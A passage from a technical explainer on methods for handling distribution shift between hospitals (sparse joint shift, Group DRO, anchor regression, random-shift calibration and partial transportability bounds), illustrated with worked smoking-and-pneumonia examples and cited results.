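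q(x_R | x_I, y) = p(x_R | x_I, y).

This is label shift within each value of the moving inputs. Suppose the moving input is age, and at every age an X-ray shows an opacity in 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. If 45 percent of B's old patients have an opacity, then (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 50 percent of them are ill. If 17 percent of its young patients have one, the same formula gives 10 percent. Neither ordinary label shift nor covariate shift allows for an outbreak that changes old patients' risk more than young patients' in this way.

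If the engineers don't know which inputs moved, they have to try each small set of inputs, looking for weights w(x_I, y) that make the source inputs match the target inputs. The best match shows which inputs moved, and its weights give the model's error rate at the target. The answer is unique only if the remaining inputs distinguish the classes well enough, whichever small set the engineers consider. This fails if more than half the inputs may move, because two candidate sets could then include every input between them, leaving none that is fixed under both.

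In one test, a model predicted COVID-19 results. The researchers raised the share of positive cases from 40 to 80 percent among older people and from 40 to 50 percent among younger people, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. The new method estimated a change of 16.7 points, Black Box Shift Estimation 26.3, and a covariate shift method 1.6.

The researchers created that shift to fit the assumption. They also tried the method on census data from different states and insurance data from different years. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated change in accuracy.

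| Task | Sparse joint shift, continuous version | Sparse joint shift, discrete version | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues say their method consistently does better than the other two, but its discrete version does slightly worse than the label shift method on the insurance data. The improvement elsewhere is substantial. The improvement is only in estimating accuracy, since they leave building models that cope with such shifts to later work.

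A hidden confounder usually breaks the assumption, because it shifts the distributions of many inputs at once. Suppose the engineers treat address as an ordinary input and allow only the joint distribution of smoking and pneumonia to shift. Among smokers with pneumonia, 85 percent live in deprived districts at A but only 60 percent at B, because fewer of those at B are poor. Under the assumption, these percentages would be equal. If the engineers use it anyway, they get a risk of −10 percent for B's smokers. This impossible number reveals the mistake, but a smaller violation could give a plausible wrong answer.

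In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, Tasche (2023) names some related assumptions, including covariate shift with posterior drift. Under this assumption, the risks may change, but patients with a higher risk at A also have a higher risk at B. This holds for smokers and non-smokers at A and B. The assumption lets the engineers keep A's ranking of patients, but it doesn't give them the risks at B.

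### Changing mixtures of known groups

Suppose hospital A records who is poor but can't predict how many poor patients the next hospital will have. The engineers can assume that the target is a new mixture of the same groups:

q(x, y) = Σ_g π_g p_g(x, y),

where p_g is the distribution within group g and the shares π_g may take any values. The average loss at the target is a weighted average of the losses in the groups, so it can't exceed the loss in the worst group. Group DRO, or worst-group training, therefore chooses the model that minimizes

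max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model f in group g. It needs no data from the target, and the model doesn't need to know a new patient's group.

The guarantee covers the average loss, not the accuracy of each prediction. In the poverty example, suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Among models that use only smoking, the one with the lowest worst-group loss predicts 78 percent for smokers and 22 percent for non-smokers. Its loss is 0.172 in both groups, so it is 0.172 at every hospital, whatever its share of poor patients. No other such model has a lower worst-group loss, because this one has the lowest loss on an equal mixture of the groups. But it makes the same predictions as a model trained at A in the ordinary way, so it overstates the risk for B's smokers by just as much. A model with B's correct risks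 would have a loss of 0.141 at B.

If no hospital records poverty, the engineers can use the hospitals as groups, but the guarantee then covers only mixtures of those hospitals. With A and B as the groups, it covers a hospital where 10 to 50 percent of patients are poor, but not one where 70 percent are.

Group DRO can fail when the target is outside the mixture of training domains. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, trained models on the two domains of coloured digits from the original Invariant Risk Minimization experiment. In any mixture of those domains, colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 percent of cases. When this relation could change freely, the error rate in the worst target was about 90 percent for Group DRO and 95 percent for ERM.

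### Anchor regression

In a linear regression, the engineers can choose how large a shift to guard against. Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, uses a variable called an anchor that marks differences within the training data, such as the domain E. Let R = Y − bX be the error of a prediction with coefficient b, and R̄ the average of R in the patient's domain. With all variables centred at zero, the method chooses b to minimize

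average of (R − R̄)² + γ × average of R̄².

The first term measures errors within domains, and the second measures how far off the average prediction is in each domain. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ favours coefficients that work equally well in every domain.

By the main theorem, this sum equals the highest mean squared error over a set of shifted target domains. The shifts may affect the inputs, the label or a hidden confounder, but only in directions in which the training domains differ. The allowed size of the shifts grows with √γ.

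In one example from the paper, X could be a blood value, U unrecorded frailty and Y days in hospital. Two equally common domains move X up or down by 1:

X = ±1 + U + noise, Y = X + 2U + noise.

U and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.67, because X also carries information about U. At the target, X moves by some amount t instead of ±1. These errors follow from the paper's equations:

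| Method | Coefficient b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 2.24 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With γ = 5, the method has the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. These results quantify the earlier trade-off between a stable predictor and an accurate one. Compared with least squares, the engineers' error is 0.8 higher when nothing shifts and 1.0 lower when the shift is 2.24.

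The causal coefficient loses its advantage if the hidden confounder shifts. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted this confounder, U, and the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size they plotted. Its error also grew with the shift.

The domain variable can therefore influence any other variable in the model, but none of them may influence it. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021), which extends the method, also specifies this. The engineers need the domain variable only for training. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that it is typically unavailable in the test data.

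Anchor regression doesn't protect against a change in a slope, as when a new laboratory method doubles every blood value. It also doesn't protect against a shift in a direction that never varied in training. The engineers also have to choose γ, and they can't tell from the training data how far the next hospital's data will shift. Anyone using published code should check how it scales γ, since *CausalShift* describes γ = 0 as least squares, whereas in the original method least squares is γ = 1.

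### Many small random changes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler, in *Calibrated inference* (2022), treat the shift itself as random. They suppose that many small, independent influences have each made some kinds of case slightly more or less common. These influences partly cancel, much as sampling errors do. For any quantity f(X, Y), the difference between its target and source averages is then approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

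s² × Var_p(f),

where s is the typical size of the shift. Everything may change, including P(Y|X), but no quantity is likely to change by much more than s standard deviations. The engineers can estimate s from variables that both hospitals record.

In the poverty example, the share of smokers falls from 50 to 26 percent, a drop of 0.48 standard deviations. If s is 0.48, the best estimate of B's prevalence, given the fall in smoking, is 0.37, the same as under covariate shift. But the model adds a margin of error, and the 95 percent range runs from 0 to 0.76. Here the engineers estimate the allowance from the data, whereas in the first example of this section they had to choose it themselves.

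One variable is not enough to estimate s, but adding others can give misleading results. If the hospitals also record 20 unrelated variables that each differ by 0.1 standard deviations, the estimate of s falls to 0.14 and the range narrows to 0.25 to 0.48, which excludes the true value of 0.212. The model fails because the hospitals' differences come from one large change in poverty, which affects smoking and pneumonia but not the other 20 variables. The model suits hospitals that differ in many small ways with no dominant cause.

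### Bounds from an incomplete graph

A causal graph may show which mechanisms changed and still not determine the error rate at the target. The engineers can then look for the worst target that fits both the graph and the source data. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. For a model h, the upper limit on its target error is

max R_q(h), over all causal models that match the source data and the graph.

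When the input and label are both binary, patients fall into only four types: those who would be ill whether or not they smoked, those who would be healthy either way, those who would be ill only if they smoked, and those who would be ill only if they didn't. A hidden confounder can make any type more likely to smoke, so the search covers the share of each type among smokers and among non-smokers.

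The result can be useless. Hospital C differs from A only in the mechanism that determines who smokes, and half the patients smoke at each hospital. If the engineers know this but not how smoking and the hidden confounder affect pneumonia, they can conclude only that the prevalence of pneumonia at C, which is actually 50 percent, is between 0 and 100 percent. It would be 100 percent if, for example, half the patients would be ill whether or not they smoked, every patient whom smoking harms smoked, and every patient whom it protects didn't. If the engineers also assume that smoking never protects anyone, the range narrows to between 11 and 89 percent.

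*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* extends the search to larger problems by modeling the mechanisms with neural networks. If a mechanism doesn't change between domains, its networks share parameters. Training fits the networks to the source data while making the error of h on the target as large as possible. The Causal Robust Optimization algorithm uses this search to train a better model. It repeatedly finds the worst target for the current model, adds simulated data from that target, and retrains.

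On the coloured digits, the final model had a worst-case error of about 25 percent, the same as a model that sees only grey images, compared with 65 percent for Invariant Risk Minimization. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their method receives a graph showing that the colour mechanism may change.

The neural search can also underestimate the worst-case error, as a simpler example in the paper shows. X and Y are binary and share a hidden cause. The target domain shares its mechanism for X with one source domain and its mechanism for Y with the other. For a classifier that predicts Y to be the opposite of X, the paper reports a worst-case error of 18 percent, but its own constraints allow 91 percent. By the paper's equations, 23 percent of cases have Y = 1 in the source that shares the target's mechanism for Y, and 14 percent have X = 1 in the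 other. If the hidden cause alone determines Y, which the source data permit, the 14 percent of target cases with X = 1 could all be among the 23 percent with Y = 1. The classifier would then be right only for the 9 percent of cases with X = 0 and Y = 1.

A possible reason is that the search stopped before reaching the worst case. The reported figure is a valid upper limit only if the search finds the true maximum, and training a neural network doesn't ensure that. Otherwise, the figure is the worst error found so far, which is a lower limit on the worst case. With binary variables, the engineers can avoid this problem by solving the version with four types exactly, as a linear program.

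*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns formulas for the upper and lower bounds on a causal effect in a new domain. The paper calls an effect partially transportable only if those bounds exclude part of the range from 0 to 1, so a result like the one for hospital C, where every value remained possible, wouldn't qualify.
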